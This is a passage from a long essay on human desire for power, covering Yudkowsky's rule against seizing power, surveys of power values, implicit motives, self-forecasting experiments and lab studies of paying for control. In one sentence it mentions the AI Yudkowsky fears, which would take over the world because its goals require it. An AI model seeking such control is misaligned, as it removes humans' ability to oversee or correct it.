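Yudkowsky defended the rule by its consequences, arguing that people who judge each case for themselves will do more harm. The rule therefore depends on a factual claim about human bias. He accepted that minds with the opposite bias, who exaggerated the harm of helping themselves, would need the opposite rule. He also didn't think the rule would apply to a well-designed AI, since he saw corruption by power as something that evolution had built into people.

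The earlier numbers show how the rule could help. Suppose someone thinks having them in power is worth 80 when it is really worth 40, and q is 0.4. Holding back is worth 68, so they take power, and the world gets 40, which is 28 points less than it could have expected if they had followed the rule.

But the rule covers only cheating to seize power. A person could follow it and still accept power that someone hands them fairly, as happens with the ring in Yudkowsky's question to Hanson.

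### When refusing helps the worst contender

One objection to such a rule is that only scrupulous people will follow it, so it could leave power to whoever has the fewest scruples. Suppose q is 0.9 and someone's time in power really would be worth 60. Holding back is worth only 28, so following the rule leaves the world 32 points worse off. Rivals who know that someone will always refuse power also have one less person to worry about.

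A comment on *[SEQ RERUN] Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* argues that a tribe with the fixed rule does better than one whose members may cheat whenever it benefits the tribe. That seems right if most members follow whichever rule they have, because members of the second tribe will often make honest mistakes about when cheating helps. But the argument doesn't answer the objection, which is about the person who would break either rule.

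Yudkowsky conceded that someone could overcome the temptation of power and then find that taking it was the only ethical choice left, but he thought anyone who claimed to be in that position should have to overcome a lot of scepticism. He admired George Washington for refusing a crown, and thought that a person who designs a working constitution deserves far more praise than the wisest king. This is a good answer when there is time to write a constitution, but it doesn't help much if a rival is about to seize power.

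Even so, the rule is probably right for most people. The case against it depends on q being high and on the person being a much better ruler than the rival, which are the two things a frightened or ambitious person is most likely to get wrong. Someone who refuses can also still help others stop the rival, whereas nobody can stop a person who takes absolute power and turns out to be wrong about themselves.

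### Wanting control of the future

A person can also decline to rule and still try to decide how everyone else will be ruled. Yudkowsky said that the programmers of a powerful AI should have it work out what humanity as a whole would want after enough reflection, and act on that, rather than give it their own values. He compared this to dividing a pie into equal shares when one could have seized all of it. Hanson replied that even such a general preference was Yudkowsky's own, and that many people would not be grateful to live under it.

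The blogger Scott Alexander had a similar ambition. In *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), he argues that competition pushes people to sacrifice whatever else they value to win, and that technology will remove the limits that have kept this in check. His solution, which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith quotes, is to put something that cares about human values in charge of the entire universe. Alexander says he doesn't mean himself and doesn't expect to be asked, although he "wouldn't object if someone personally offered me the job".

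Alexander is half joking, but his answer is more informative than a flat refusal because he says he would accept power but isn't pursuing it. Carlsmith thinks the difference between accepting power and pursuing it is very important. Many people might say yes to power if it required no sacrifice and raised no ethical problems, but very few of them are trying to become dictator. A real offer of absolute power would almost certainly raise ethical problems, though, and we can't tell from Alexander's remark what he would do then.

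If Alexander is right about competition, V(nobody) is low, and there is a case for taking control even without a wicked rival. Carlsmith shares some of his worries but is uneasy about what they imply. Someone who doesn't trust nature, markets or intelligence to produce anything good will want a person with values like their own to control the future, and they fit that description best themselves. Greater wisdom would normally be a reason to put someone else in charge, such as Abraham Lincoln. But if superintelligence could make anyone as wise as Lincoln, the candidates would differ only in their values, and most people prefer their own.

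Carlsmith takes this line of thought to a deliberately absurd conclusion. Since reading a book or falling in love might slightly change a person's values, they can't even trust who they will be tomorrow, and must become dictator today. Neither he nor Yudkowsky endorses this, but it is hard to say where someone who starts from this much distrust should stop. Such a person also begins to resemble the AI that Yudkowsky fears, which would take over the world because its goals require it.

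Carlsmith thinks there are good reasons to be suspicious of people who seek power, even for a good cause. Many people want power and status for their own sake, and many rulers have found noble reasons for oppressing others. He admits that some of the suspicion may be less respectable, since power tends to look worse when somebody else has it. He also accepts that decent people need enough power to protect themselves. But they don't need absolute power for that, and societies have developed checks and balances partly so that nobody has to depend on how someone else would use it.

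Anyone weighing their own rule against a rival's should therefore first ask whether they could ensure that neither of them gets absolute power. Hanson allowed for this when he said he would grab the ring only if he believed no deal was possible. But someone who secretly wanted the ring would be quick to believe that no deal was possible.

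## What people say about wanting power

When researchers ask people what matters most in their lives, power usually comes last. Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, compared ratings of ten kinds of value by adults in 13 nations, about 14,000 schoolteachers in 56 nations, and about 19,000 college students in 54. Power had the lowest average rating in all three groups.

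Respondents rated each item as a guiding principle in their own lives, from −1 ("opposed to my principles") through 0 ("not important") to 7 ("of supreme importance"). Four items measured power: social power, authority, wealth and preserving one's public image. Because people in some countries give higher ratings to everything, Schwartz and Bardi adjusted the figures so that every sample averaged about 4 overall. After the adjustment, power averaged between 2.35 and 2.39. Benevolence, which covers being helpful, honest and loyal to people one knows, ranked first, averaging between 4.59 and 4.72. American students rated power at 2.67, above the international average for students, but still ranked it last.

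People who give authority a low rating might still accept it, though. Even 2.35 is well above "not important", and the ranking only shows what people put first. Someone who cares more about family than about authority might still take authority if the family lost nothing. The ranking is therefore better evidence of how many people would pursue power, which usually means giving up other things, than of how many would accept it.

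A low average can also hide a few people who value power highly, and they are presumably the most likely to seek high office. If nine people in ten rated power at 2 and the tenth rated it at 6, the average would be 2.4, about what the surveys found.

The items only roughly measure the desire for control over others. A person who longs for authority but doesn't care about money or appearances would get a middling score for power. "Influential" and "ambitious" count towards achievement, which came sixth among adults and teachers and fourth among students. *Who wants Power?* (Gomez-Martinez and Herz, 2025) points out that survey questions usually mix up wanting power for itself and wanting it for what it brings. Newer surveys don't necessarily measure this better. The Human Values Scale, documented by the German social science institute GESIS, has only two items about power out of 21.

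### Polls about high office

Polls about the American presidency come a little closer to measuring interest in ruling a country. In February 2022, YouGov asked 4,257 US adults how interested they would be in being president for a day. Fifty-five percent were not very interested or not interested at all, while 48 percent of men and 31 percent of women were interested. The question is almost only about accepting power, because a one-day president doesn't need to campaign. But a day is too short to do much, so some people may have turned it down as pointless.

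When YouGov offered Americans a choice of three jobs, 27 percent picked president, 26 percent Chief Justice and 9 percent Speaker of the House, while 31 percent said none appealed. So about six in ten would like one of the most powerful jobs in the country, at least if they didn't have to do anything to get it.

In the same poll, 43 percent of all respondents thought they would do better than the average president, and 14 percent thought they would do worse. Among those interested in the job, the figures were 63 and 7 percent. Some may be right, but most have presumably never run anything like a government, and such confidence makes the lesser-evil argument more dangerous.

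An older Gallup survey of American teenagers, *Does the Road to the White House Start in High School?*, found that 20 percent wanted to be president. One of them, a 14-year-old from Omaha, said that the presidency was more powerful than Congress or the Supreme Court, and that he hoped to leave the nation a little better for the next generation. The poll doesn't show which of these mattered more to him, and he may not have known himself.

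None of these polls measures desire for absolute power, since a president is constrained by courts, Congress and the next election. Pollsters don't seem to have asked in any major survey whether people would want to rule without such checks. They have asked whether people would like to live under someone who does, and the answers depend heavily on the wording. In one British poll, 52 percent of people aged 13 to 27 agreed that the country would be better off with a strong leader "who does not have to bother with parliament and elections". Soon afterwards, King's College London's *Just 6% of Gen Z* (2025) put the share who wanted a dictator at 6 percent.

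According to Focaldata's *Does Gen Z really want a dictatorship*, the later survey showed each of 2,032 young people one of three versions of the statement, and only one version used the word "dictator". The 52 and 6 percent figures come from different polls, so wording may not explain the whole difference. Still, the two descriptions could describe much the same ruler. Wording would probably also affect answers about taking absolute power, with far fewer people saying yes to "Would you like to be a dictator?" than to "Would you take charge if nobody could stop you from ending poverty?"

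### Influence over others or freedom from them

People who say they want power may want autonomy, meaning freedom from other people's control, rather than control over others. Psychologists tried to separate the two in nine studies in Europe, the United States and India. Some studies measured how people experienced their power, and others changed it experimentally. People who experienced power as autonomy wanted more of it, and gaining autonomy satisfied the desire for power, but influence over others had neither effect.

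According to the Association for Psychological Science's *It's All About Control*, M. Ena Inesi of London Business School and her colleagues found that people who lack power want more choice, and people who have plenty of choice strive less for power. Power and choice both seem to give people a feeling of control.

If this is right, most people would have all the power they want long before they ruled a country. A secure job, some savings and a tolerable boss might be enough. It would also mean that many people who seek influence to feel free will be disappointed. *Does influence beget autonomy?* (Leach, Weick and Lammers, 2017) combined data from about 800 people and found that those with more influence over others did not have more personal autonomy. Participants in the US, the UK, Germany and India recalled events in which they had a lot or a little of each (University of Kent, *Gaining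 influence over others does not increase autonomy*).

The finding is less reassuring about people who already rule. A dictator whose colleagues can remove him is still under their control, so he could keep taking power until nobody could threaten him, even if he only wanted to be left alone. A desire for autonomy might therefore make ordinary people less likely to pursue great power but make rulers less willing to give it up.

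People may care more about influence than they say, because "I want to be free" is a much more respectable thing to say than "I want others to do as I tell them". Gomez-Martinez and Herz found that, when the choice involved real money, 41 percent of 1,514 participants would pay to keep deciding how much two strangers earned, although this gave them no extra control over their own lives.

### Giving the acceptable answer

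Schwartz and Bardi think power ranks last because societies depend on cooperation. Pursuing power often means harming or exploiting others, so parents and teachers discourage it. By their account, the ranking reflects which values societies approve of. Respondents may have adopted those values, or they may only know which answer sounds good.

Schwartz and Bardi argue that the answers are mostly sincere. People's ratings correlate with their behavior, including how they vote, which occupations they choose and whether they cooperate or compete. In Finland and Israel, researchers found that people who tend to present themselves in a flattering light didn't rate values differently from anyone else.

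This is good evidence that differences in people's ratings reflect real differences between them, but much weaker evidence that the average is right. If everyone understated their interest in power by one point, the people who cared most about it would still have the highest scores. The ratings would predict behaviour just as well and would still be unrelated to flattering self-presentation, so no correlation could show that the average was a point too low.

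A list experiment could estimate how many people would take absolute power but won't say so. The researcher randomly splits respondents into two groups. One group sees four harmless statements, and the other sees the same four plus "I would take absolute power if someone offered it to me." Everyone reports only how many statements are true of them, so nobody has to admit to any particular one. As an invented example, if the first group averages 1.8 true statements and the second averages 2.1, the difference of 0.3 suggests that 30 percent of people would take power. If only 12 percent say so when an interviewer asks them directly, that suggests about 18 percent are hiding it.

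The method is imprecise. With 1,000 people in each group and a standard deviation of one statement, the 30 percent estimate would have a margin of error of about nine points. It also assumes that adding the fifth statement doesn't change how people count the other four. Nobody seems to have run such an experiment on absolute power. Even a perfect one would detect only people who know they would say yes. It would miss the young revolutionary in Yudkowsky's theory, who sincerely believes he has no taste for ruling and so wouldn't count the fifth statement.

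### The implicit power motive

Some psychologists doubt that people can report their own motives accurately, even in private. They distinguish the motives people ascribe to themselves from implicit motives, which operate outside awareness. *Meta-analytic evidence of low convergence between implicit and explicit measures* (Köllner and Schultheiss, 2014) defines the implicit need for power as a capacity to get pleasure from having an impact on others. That is close to valuing power for its own sake, but it is much broader than wanting to rule, since a teacher or a comedian could have it too.

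Researchers usually measure this need with the Picture Story Exercise. *The implicit power motive predicts decisions in line with perceived instrumentality* describes a version in which participants look at six pictures, including two boxers, a couple by a river, and a ship's captain with a passenger. They see each picture for ten seconds, then have two to four minutes to write a story about who the people are, what they want and what happens next. Coders then look for power imagery, which *Implicit Motives and Men's Perceived Constraint in Fatherhood* defines as a character's concern with having impact or influence on others. A story in which the captain bullies the passenger into paying more would probably count as power imagery, while one in which they are old friends catching up would not.

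Researchers developed the scoring rules by arousing a motive in one group of people but not in another, then comparing the stories the two groups wrote, according to the Human Motivation & Affective Neuroscience Lab's *Assessment of implicit motives*. Language models can now do the scoring. In *Automatic implicit motive codings are at least as accurate as humans'* (2025), their power scores agreed closely with human coders' scores, at 0.87 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The models also reproduced the results of two classic arousal experiments.

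People who call themselves power-hungry barely write more about power than others do, though they would tend to if people knew their own motives and reported them honestly. Köllner and Schultheiss combined studies that had measured motives through both self-reports and writing. Across 20 samples with 2,282 people, the correlation between the two measures for power was 0.038. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from −0.055 to 0.131, so the true correlation could easily be zero.

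A correlation of 0.038 is almost useless for prediction. If both scores follow a bell curve, someone who scores in the top half on the questionnaire for wanting power has about a 51 percent chance of scoring in the top half on the picture test. Even at the upper end of the interval, the chance would be only 54 percent. People who deny wanting power are about as likely as anyone else to have a strong implicit motive, so their denial is little evidence for or against a hidden desire for power.

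Köllner and Schultheiss expected the correlation to be weakest for power, because people might hide a wish to dominate but have no reason to hide a wish for success or friendship. It was slightly lower for power than for achievement (0.139) or affiliation (0.116), but the confidence intervals overlapped, so the results don't show that people are especially secretive about power. Their preferred explanation for all three low correlations is that people have two separate systems of motivation, one driven by emotion and the other by how they see themselves. If so, someone could sincerely say that power means nothing to them and still enjoy it greatly once they had it.

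Another possibility is that the picture test doesn't measure motives very well. Some psychologists would like to replace it with questionnaires, which are much quicker. The test also tends to get low values of Cronbach's alpha, a common statistic that is high when the parts of a test agree. This is because a person may write about power after one picture and not after the next. In *Measuring the Reliability of Picture Story Exercises like the TAT*, Gruber and Kreuzpointner (2013) argue that researchers are misapplying the statistic and should compare the scoring categories instead of the pictures. They generally got higher values this way in three sets of data.

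That defence seems reasonable, since pictures of boxers and of couples by a river prompt different stories. But a consistent test can still measure something else, such as how easily a person thinks of conflict when inventing a plot, which might give a good crime novelist a very high score. The arousal experiments address only part of this problem. They show that people's stories change when researchers arouse a motive, but not that lasting differences between two people's stories reflect how much each of them wants power.

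Researchers also disagree about which tests measure implicit motives. In the Multi-Motive Grid, test-takers look at ambiguous pictures and say whether statements about the people in them are true. Some psychologists have used it to measure implicit motives, but Schultheiss (2021), in *Discrepancies Between Explicit Feelings of Power and Implicit Power Motives*, argues that it measures something close to what people say about themselves. He may be right, but if specialists reclassified every test that agreed with questionnaires, the remaining tests would disagree with questionnaires whatever people's motives were.

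Measures that don't depend on words could help settle the matter. In *Motive-specific affective contingencies and their relevance for personality and motivated behavior*, Dufner et al. (2023) recorded the facial muscle activity of people looking at pictures of friendly scenes. Those who smiled more, even very slightly, also reported a stronger wish for affiliation and were more sociable on video. Smiling was only marginally linked to their picture-story scores. So people seem to know something about how much they like company, though few have any reason to hide it.

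## How well people predict their own conduct

People who don't know what motivates them might still know what they would do. Most self-prediction experiments test this with two similar groups. One group predicts what it would do and the other faces the situation, because people who have just made a prediction may try to act in line with it. Comparing the groups shows how far the average prediction is from average behaviour, but not which people were wrong about themselves.

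In most of these experiments people expect to behave better than they do, though in a few they behave better than they expected.

### Orders from someone in charge

Stanley Milgram's research on obedience, first published in 1963, is the best-known case. An experimenter told participants to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks. The participants didn't know that this person was an actor who received no shocks. In Milgram's first study, 65 percent went on to the highest level, which appeared to be lethal. According to W. W. Norton's *Obedience to Authority*, a group of psychiatrists predicted that fewer than 1 percent would. Most people who learn about the results still believe they would never go so far themselves.

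Ethics committees have since discouraged experiments of this kind, so Piero Bocchiaro, Philip Zimbardo and Paul Van Lange devised a milder one for *To defy or not to defy* (2012). The 149 participants, all students at VU University in Amsterdam, came to the laboratory one at a time. A stern, formally dressed experimenter asked each for the names of a few fellow students. He then described an earlier experiment in Rome, in which six people had panicked after some time alone, unable to see or hear anything. Some had hallucinated, and he had carried on when two of the six asked him to stop.

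He said he wanted to repeat the experiment in Amsterdam, and asked the student to write a statement persuading the friends the student had just named to take part. The statement had to include at least two of the words "exciting", "incredible", "great" and "superb", and it couldn't mention any harmful effects. He went away for three minutes to give the student time to think, then left them for seven minutes in a room with a computer, a mailbox and forms for reporting him anonymously to a university committee.

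Of the 149 students, 114 (76.5 percent) wrote the statement and did not report him. Nine wrote it and then reported him, 21 refused to write it but did not report him, and five refused and reported him. Bocchiaro and his colleagues described the same situation in detail to another 138 students at the university. Only 3.6 percent of them thought they would obey, and 64.5 percent thought they would report him.

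Of the forecasters, 96.4 percent said they would defy the experimenter, while 23.5 percent of the participants did. Suppose the two groups were alike, and that everyone who really would defy him also said so. Then 24.4 percent of those who said they would defy him (23.5 divided by 96.4) would actually do it. A student's promise to defy him should therefore raise one's estimate that they will by less than one percentage point.

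The same calculation works for other forecasts. If a share *r* of people would do something and a share *s* say they would, the chance that someone who says so would do it is at most *r*/*s*. When nearly everyone says so, *s* is close to 1, so that chance can be only slightly higher than *r*, even if most people who say so are sincere.

Bocchiaro and his colleagues also gave the participants questionnaires about six personality traits and how they like to divide benefits with other people. Neither measure distinguished the students who obeyed from those who didn't, but only 35 students defied the experimenter in some way, so the comparison could easily have missed a modest difference.

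Vanity probably contributed to the bad forecasts, since the forecasters thought an average student was more likely to obey than they were. But they put that chance at only 18.8 percent, so they were badly wrong about other people too. They seem to have underestimated how hard it is to refuse a man in a suit while he stands there waiting. People may also misjudge what moves whistle-blowers. Chicago Booth's *Whistle-Blowers Act out of a Sense of Morality* describes a survey of 150 people from many professions, who overestimated the influence of the organisation's features and were poor at predicting the influence of loyalty and concern for others.

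People don't obey every order, though. Bocchiaro and Zimbardo (2010), in *Defying Unjust Authority*, told participants to make 15 increasingly hostile comments to another person whenever he failed at a task. Only 30 percent made all 15. Someone who predicted that most people would refuse would have been right about this experiment and badly wrong about the Amsterdam one, and it is hard to see how they could have told the two apart beforehand.

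### When doing the right thing costs something

People also overestimate themselves when nobody is giving orders. Epley and Dunning (2000), in *Feeling "holier than thou"*, asked students about ordinary good deeds. *The Psychologist* reports that in one large psychology class, 90 percent of the students eligible to vote in a coming US presidential election said they would, and 61 percent did. Other students, who knew only a few facts about each of them, such as how interested they were in the election, predicted that 67 percent would vote. Similarly, 83 percent of students expected to buy a daffodil for a cancer charity, and 43 percent did. They had predicted that 56 percent of their peers would buy one.

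In both cases the forecasts about other people were much closer to the truth. This suggests that someone who says they would refuse power should ask what most people would do in that position and assume they would act much the same. But the Amsterdam students got other people wrong too. A likely reason is that most people know someone who meant to vote and didn't, while few students have met an experimenter like that one. Almost nobody has seen an acquaintance handle absolute power, so forecasts about others may not help much there either.

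Intentions are still useful for predicting behaviour. In 2002 the psychologist Paschal Sheeran combined ten earlier meta-analyses, covering 422 studies, and found an average correlation of 0.53 between what people intended to do and what they did. If both follow a bell curve, someone whose intention is stronger than average has about a 68 percent chance of also being above average in behaviour, compared with the 51 percent for predicting picture-test scores from questionnaires about power.

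Part of that correlation may arise because people intend to do what they already do. In 2006 Thomas Webb and Sheeran therefore looked at 47 experiments that tried to change people's intentions. On average, the experiments strengthened intentions by 0.66 standard deviations but changed behaviour by only 0.36. Much of this research is about health habits such as exercise, which people have had many chances to learn about. The correlation can also be high even if nearly everyone overestimates themselves, as long as the people with the strongest intentions still do the most.

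The gap between what people predict and what they do can be very large when good behaviour costs money. In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) gave 20 people in Cambridge £20 each. In each of 20 rounds, participants could spend part of £1 to weaken a painful electric shock to another volunteer, or the full £1 to cancel it. At the end, a random draw would multiply whatever they had left by up to ten, so someone who spent nothing could go home with as much as £200. The participants had met the volunteer and felt a mild shock themselves, and after each decision they watched the volunteer's hand on a screen. The volunteer was secretly working with the experimenters, who were playing recordings of real shocks from an earlier session.

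These participants kept £12.52 on average. Another 26 people, who only read a short description and imagined taking part, said they would keep an average of £1.53. All 20 of the real participants kept something, while 7 percent of those who imagined it said they would.

The last comparison is a little unfair, because the people reading the description were asked only whether they would spend the £20 to stop all the shocks or keep it. A real participant who paid to stop 19 of the 20 shocks would still count as having kept money. The difference in pounds is harder to explain away, since the real participants kept well over half of what they had. The result would also have surprised most people. When FeldmanHall and colleagues asked a separate group of 88 people whether participants would do more or less harm if the choice were real, 74 percent said less.

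People may have lied about what they would do to look good, or they may have answered honestly but couldn't imagine the situation well enough. To find out which, FeldmanHall and colleagues made the imaginary version more and more realistic. Some people read a longer description, and others worked through all 20 rounds on a computer. A last group of 15 also met the volunteer and felt the sample shock, so that only the money and the later shocks were imaginary. People kept more with each step, and the last group kept almost exactly as much as the people playing for real.

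The group had only fifteen people, but the result is evidence against lying as the main explanation, because anyone who wanted to look good had at least as much reason to lie after meeting the volunteer. More probably, a short description makes the moral rule obvious but leaves the temptation vague. If so, "Would you take absolute power?" is about the worst way to ask, because it mentions what people disapprove of and omits everything that might make them want it.

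### Keeping a good opinion of oneself

People give in to temptation more easily when they can still think of themselves as fair. *In a very different voice* (1997), by University of Kansas psychologist Daniel Batson and his colleagues, describes an experiment on this. Each participant divided two tasks, one with a reward and one dull, between themselves and another person. Sixteen of the 20 participants took the task with the reward, and afterwards only one of the 20 said this was the moral thing to do.

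In a second study, the experimenters suggested flipping a coin. Ten of 20 participants did, and nine of those ten got the better task. If all ten had followed a fair coin, the chance of at least nine getting the better task would have been about 1 percent, so several of them had presumably ignored or reinterpreted the result. Yet people who flipped the coin and took the better task rated their conduct as more moral than people who took it without flipping rated theirs.

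Batson, Thompson and Chen found in *Moral hypocrisy: addressing some alternatives* that the honest winners, who had every right to feel good, didn't account for the higher ratings. They also did not find that people had cheated because they weren't thinking about social standards. In *Moral Hypocrisy: Appearing Moral to Oneself Without Being So*, Batson, Thompson and colleagues (1999) found evidence that people keep a good opinion of themselves by avoiding the comparison between what they did and what they think is right.

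Psychologists disagree about how much the people flipping the coin deceive themselves. In *Moral hypocrisy: impression management or self-deception?*, which involved 256 people in three studies, participants agreed to let a fair coin decide who got what only if they could fudge the result. That looks like a plan to cheat. But many people may flip the coin hoping to win honestly, and look for excuses only when they lose. If so, they are sincere when they agree to abide by the coin, and no one could tell from their manner that they would later break the agreement.

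### Overrated self-control

People also misjudge how well they will resist a temptation once they are close to it. Loran Nordgren, Frank van Harreveld and Joop van der Pligt call this the restraint bias and report four studies of it in *The Restraint Bias* (2009). National Geographic's *People who think they are more restrained are more likely to succumb* describes how they ran the studies.

In one study, 79 people entering or leaving a cafeteria chose a snack to take away. If they brought it back uneaten a week later, they could keep it and get four euros. People who had just eaten were more confident of their self-control, so they chose snacks they liked better. They were also less likely to bring them back. In another study, 72 students spent either two or 20 minutes memorising numbers. Those who had spent two minutes were more confident that they could cope with tiredness, and planned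 to leave more of their studying until the last week of term.

Nordgren and his colleagues then gave 53 smokers a sham test and told them, at random, that they had high or low self-control. The smokers could win money by watching the film *Coffee and Cigarettes* without smoking, and more money if they kept a cigarette closer to them. Those who believed they had high self-control typically held the cigarette in their hand, while the others typically left it on the desk. The confident smokers were three times as likely to light up. Because the researchers had assigned the test results at random, the smokers' confidence must have caused the difference, though "three times" is a rough figure with so few smokers.

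The last study followed 55 people who had gone three weeks without smoking. Those most confident in their self-control made less effort to avoid other smokers, and more of them had relapsed four months later. This is weaker evidence, because the confident people may have differed in other ways, such as how much they wanted to quit.

If the same is true of power, people who are sure they could handle it will be more willing to take it and no better at resisting its temptations. Kellogg School of Management's *The power of temptation* (2009) quotes Nordgren wondering how much oversight business and political leaders need, though he was extrapolating far beyond his research on snacks and cigarettes.

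### When people behave better than they expect

People also sometimes expect to behave worse than they do. In *Are We More Moral Than We Think?*, Teper, Inzlicht and Page-Gould (2011) gave students at the University of Toronto 15 simple but tedious sums and promised them $5 for getting at least ten right. The experimenters told them that a software glitch would reveal the answer if they pressed the space bar. The students believed that nobody could tell whether they had pressed it. Those who took the test cheated on an average of 0.96 problems. Another group, who went through the same problems and said whether they would look at each answer, expected to cheat on an average of 4.82.

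In a pilot study, Teper and colleagues had asked for only one forecast and found a gap of about the same size between forecast and conduct. This suggests that the gap in the main study did not arise just because asking people 15 times whether they would cheat put the idea into their heads.

The researchers think emotion explains the gap between predicted and actual cheating. All the students wore sensors, which the experimenter falsely said were no longer recording. Students who had a real chance to cheat showed more physical arousal than those who only imagined it, and in a statistical analysis this difference accounted for much of the gap. On this view, someone imagining the test thinks about the $5 but doesn't feel the nervousness or guilt that would stop them from pressing the key. But the analysis used only about 40 students, and its estimate of how much cheating the arousal prevented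 ranges from half a problem to 12. The explanation is therefore plausible but far from established.

The gap is solid, at least for this test. Bø and Sjåstad repeated the experiment online in *Revisiting the moral forecasting error* (2024), first with 1,839 Canadians and then with 1,381 Americans. Both times, one group predicted how much they would cheat, and another group who had the chance cheated much less than that, by about 0.7 standard deviations. But the gap disappeared when the Canadians were tested with the "mind game", in which people make a guess in their heads and later report whether it was right, so that only they can know if they lied. In both experiments, people also expected others to cheat much more than they would themselves, so people can be too pessimistic about their own conduct and still feel morally superior.

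People's predictions can also be right on average but wrong about individuals. Half of a group might say they would do something, and the other half might be the ones who do it. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, looked for this kind of mismatch. Students rated ten imaginary dilemmas in which someone could sacrifice one person to save several. A week or two later, 192 of them came to a laboratory one at a time and saw a cage with five mice and another with one. The experimenter said that in 20 seconds the five would get a very painful shock, unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse instead.

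Eighty-four percent pressed the button, compared with 66 percent of 83 other students who only imagined the situation. The ratings of the ten dilemmas helped predict what students said they would do about imaginary mice, but not what students did about real ones. Scores for empathy and psychopathy didn't predict the real choice either.

No shocks were given, and many students suspected this; on average they thought it 55 percent likely. Only about 31 students chose to let the five mice be shocked, so it is hard to detect how they differed from the rest. None of the students who faced the real mice had predicted what they would do with mice. The experiment therefore compared their conduct with their general moral outlook, which is a harder test than asking them to predict their own behaviour.

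In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, a larger follow-up to the mouse experiment, 794 participants could let two volunteers receive a real, painful shock or redirect it to a third. Participants' answers to imaginary dilemmas did "moderately predict" their real choices, though Bostyn, in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*, calls the connection "only very modest". Either way, people's answers to such dilemmas give some indication of what they will do, which is more than the mouse experiment suggested.

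The participants then faced the same choice again, and about a third switched, mostly to spread the pain more fairly. Bostyn says that knowing someone's first decision did not help predict their second. This is consistent with two-thirds of people repeating their choice, because if 80 percent chose one particular option in each round, 32 percent would switch even if the two choices were unrelated. So watching someone make a hard decision may not help much in predicting their next one, once the first has changed the situation.

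### What pushes forecasts one way or the other

Teper and colleagues think emotion can push people in either direction, depending on what the situation makes them feel. That seems right, but we can't use it to predict which feeling will be strongest. Participants in Cambridge watched somebody's hand jerk in pain, which must have been at least as upsetting as pressing a space bar, yet they kept most of the money.

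The difference probably depends partly on what people had to give up to behave well. The Toronto students could earn their $5 honestly by doing some easy arithmetic, so cheating mainly saved them effort. In Cambridge, people had to give up money to spare the volunteer, and each pound they kept might have grown to ten. People who only imagine such a choice give up the money easily because they never had it.

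It also seems to matter whether people can hide what they are doing from themselves. Someone who presses a key to see an answer knows they are cheating, and they have to press it 15 times to cheat on every problem. In the mind game they only have to misremember a guess, and people behaved no better than they had forecast. The coin-flippers could tell themselves that the first toss didn't count. This is only a guess about why the results differ, because the tasks differed in other ways too.

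People under pressure from an authority mostly behave worse than they forecast, because refusing is easy when they only imagine it. In the Amsterdam laboratory, a student who refused had to disappoint someone face to face, while going along with him required no decision. But people don't always underestimate how often they will do whatever is easiest. In the mouse experiment, sitting still was easiest, and more people acted than the forecasts implied.

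### How far this carries to power

None of these experiments offered anyone power over others beyond a few shocks or a dull task, and the largest prize was £200. The obedience experiments apply most directly to the people a would-be ruler needs as helpers. An officer who says "I would never go along with that" is making the same kind of forecast as the students in Amsterdam, and his forecast deserves about as much confidence as theirs. But three-quarters of officers wouldn't necessarily obey, since the soldiers in Seoul hesitated and most of the people whom Bocchiaro and Zimbardo told to insult a stranger eventually refused.

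A person offered absolute power would face most of the conditions that make people too optimistic when they predict their own conduct. They would give up far more than £20 by refusing. Other people would often urge them to accept, as Bashar al-Asad's father did. They could also accept and still think well of themselves by reasoning that accepting was the lesser evil.

Pursuing power may be different, because some acts it requires, such as betraying a colleague, are as obviously wrong as pressing the space bar was for the Toronto students. Some people who imagine they could be ruthless would probably lose their nerve, just as many of those students were more honest than they expected to be.

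A promise not to keep power looks less reliable than a promise not to accept or pursue it. A ruler can break it by simply staying in office, and if he promised to leave "once the emergency is over", he also decides when the emergency has ended. He may also have accepted office because he was confident that he could give it up. No experiment has compared promises about accepting, pursuing and keeping power, so this ranking is a guess.

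Better questions might make forecasts more accurate. A survey could describe allies who expect the respondent to accept, a rival who will take over otherwise, and everything the respondent would lose by refusing. But FeldmanHall and colleagues had to compare their most detailed version with what people did for real money to know it was accurate, and nobody can make that comparison for absolute power.

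## Experiments in which people can buy power

Economists can sell people a little power over one another in a laboratory, though not absolute power, and see what they pay for it. If someone gives up $1 to decide what a stranger earns, and gets nothing else for it, then deciding must be worth at least $1 to them. This method avoids the main problem with surveys about power because participants don't have to describe their motives, or even understand them.

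It is hard to tell why people in these experiments paid for power. The owner of a small company might insist on making every decision to protect her own income, because she thinks her staff will earn more if she is in charge, or simply because she enjoys being the one who decides. Only the last motive reflects the intrinsic value of power, and economists needed several attempts to separate it from the others.

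### Control over one's own income

Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013), in *The Lure of Authority*, paired a principal with an agent. Each pair had to pick one of many projects, and the choice affected what both earned. The principal started with the right to choose and could keep it or hand it to the agent. Principals often kept it even when they would have earned more by handing it over. They may have liked having power, but some may have feared they would regret delegating the decision if they then lost money.

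Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, measured how much money the right to decide is worth to people. They first found the terms on which a principal was indifferent between keeping control and delegating. Each option amounted to a lottery with known prizes and chances. Later they showed the principal the same two lotteries, without mentioning control or delegation, and asked what guaranteed sum each was worth to her. Suppose she valued the lottery from keeping control at 90 and the one from delegating at 100. She had been indifferent between them when keeping control also gave her the right to decide, so that right must have been worth 10 to her. The large majority of participants placed a positive value on the right to decide.

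Most people may therefore be willing to pay for control, but not necessarily for control over others. A principal who delegates also lets someone else determine her income. Bartling and colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't tell whether people wanted to affect another person's earnings or disliked having another person affect theirs. Someone who doesn't want to rule anybody could still pay to keep others from affecting her earnings, just as people who say in surveys that they want power may mean that they want freedom.

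### Setting a stranger's earnings

Pikulina and Tergiman, who quote this admission, removed the second motive in *Preferences for Power* (2020). Their game has two anonymous players, A and B, who each earn $12.30 if A does nothing. In each of ten rounds, A sees a price between minus 25 cents and $2. If A accepts it, A can set B's earnings anywhere from $0 to $16.30. B makes no decisions, so B can't affect A's income either way.

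The 288 participants, all undergraduates at Pennsylvania State University, made their choices as if they were A and never learned which role they had been given. Each had also chosen between lotteries and fixed payments, and their final payment could have come from that task instead. B therefore couldn't tell whether A had been kind or cruel, and A had no reputation to protect.

About 81 percent of participants took this small power when it was free. When it cost money, 64 percent paid for it at least once, and 8 percent paid at every price up to $2, which was about a sixth of what they would otherwise have earned.

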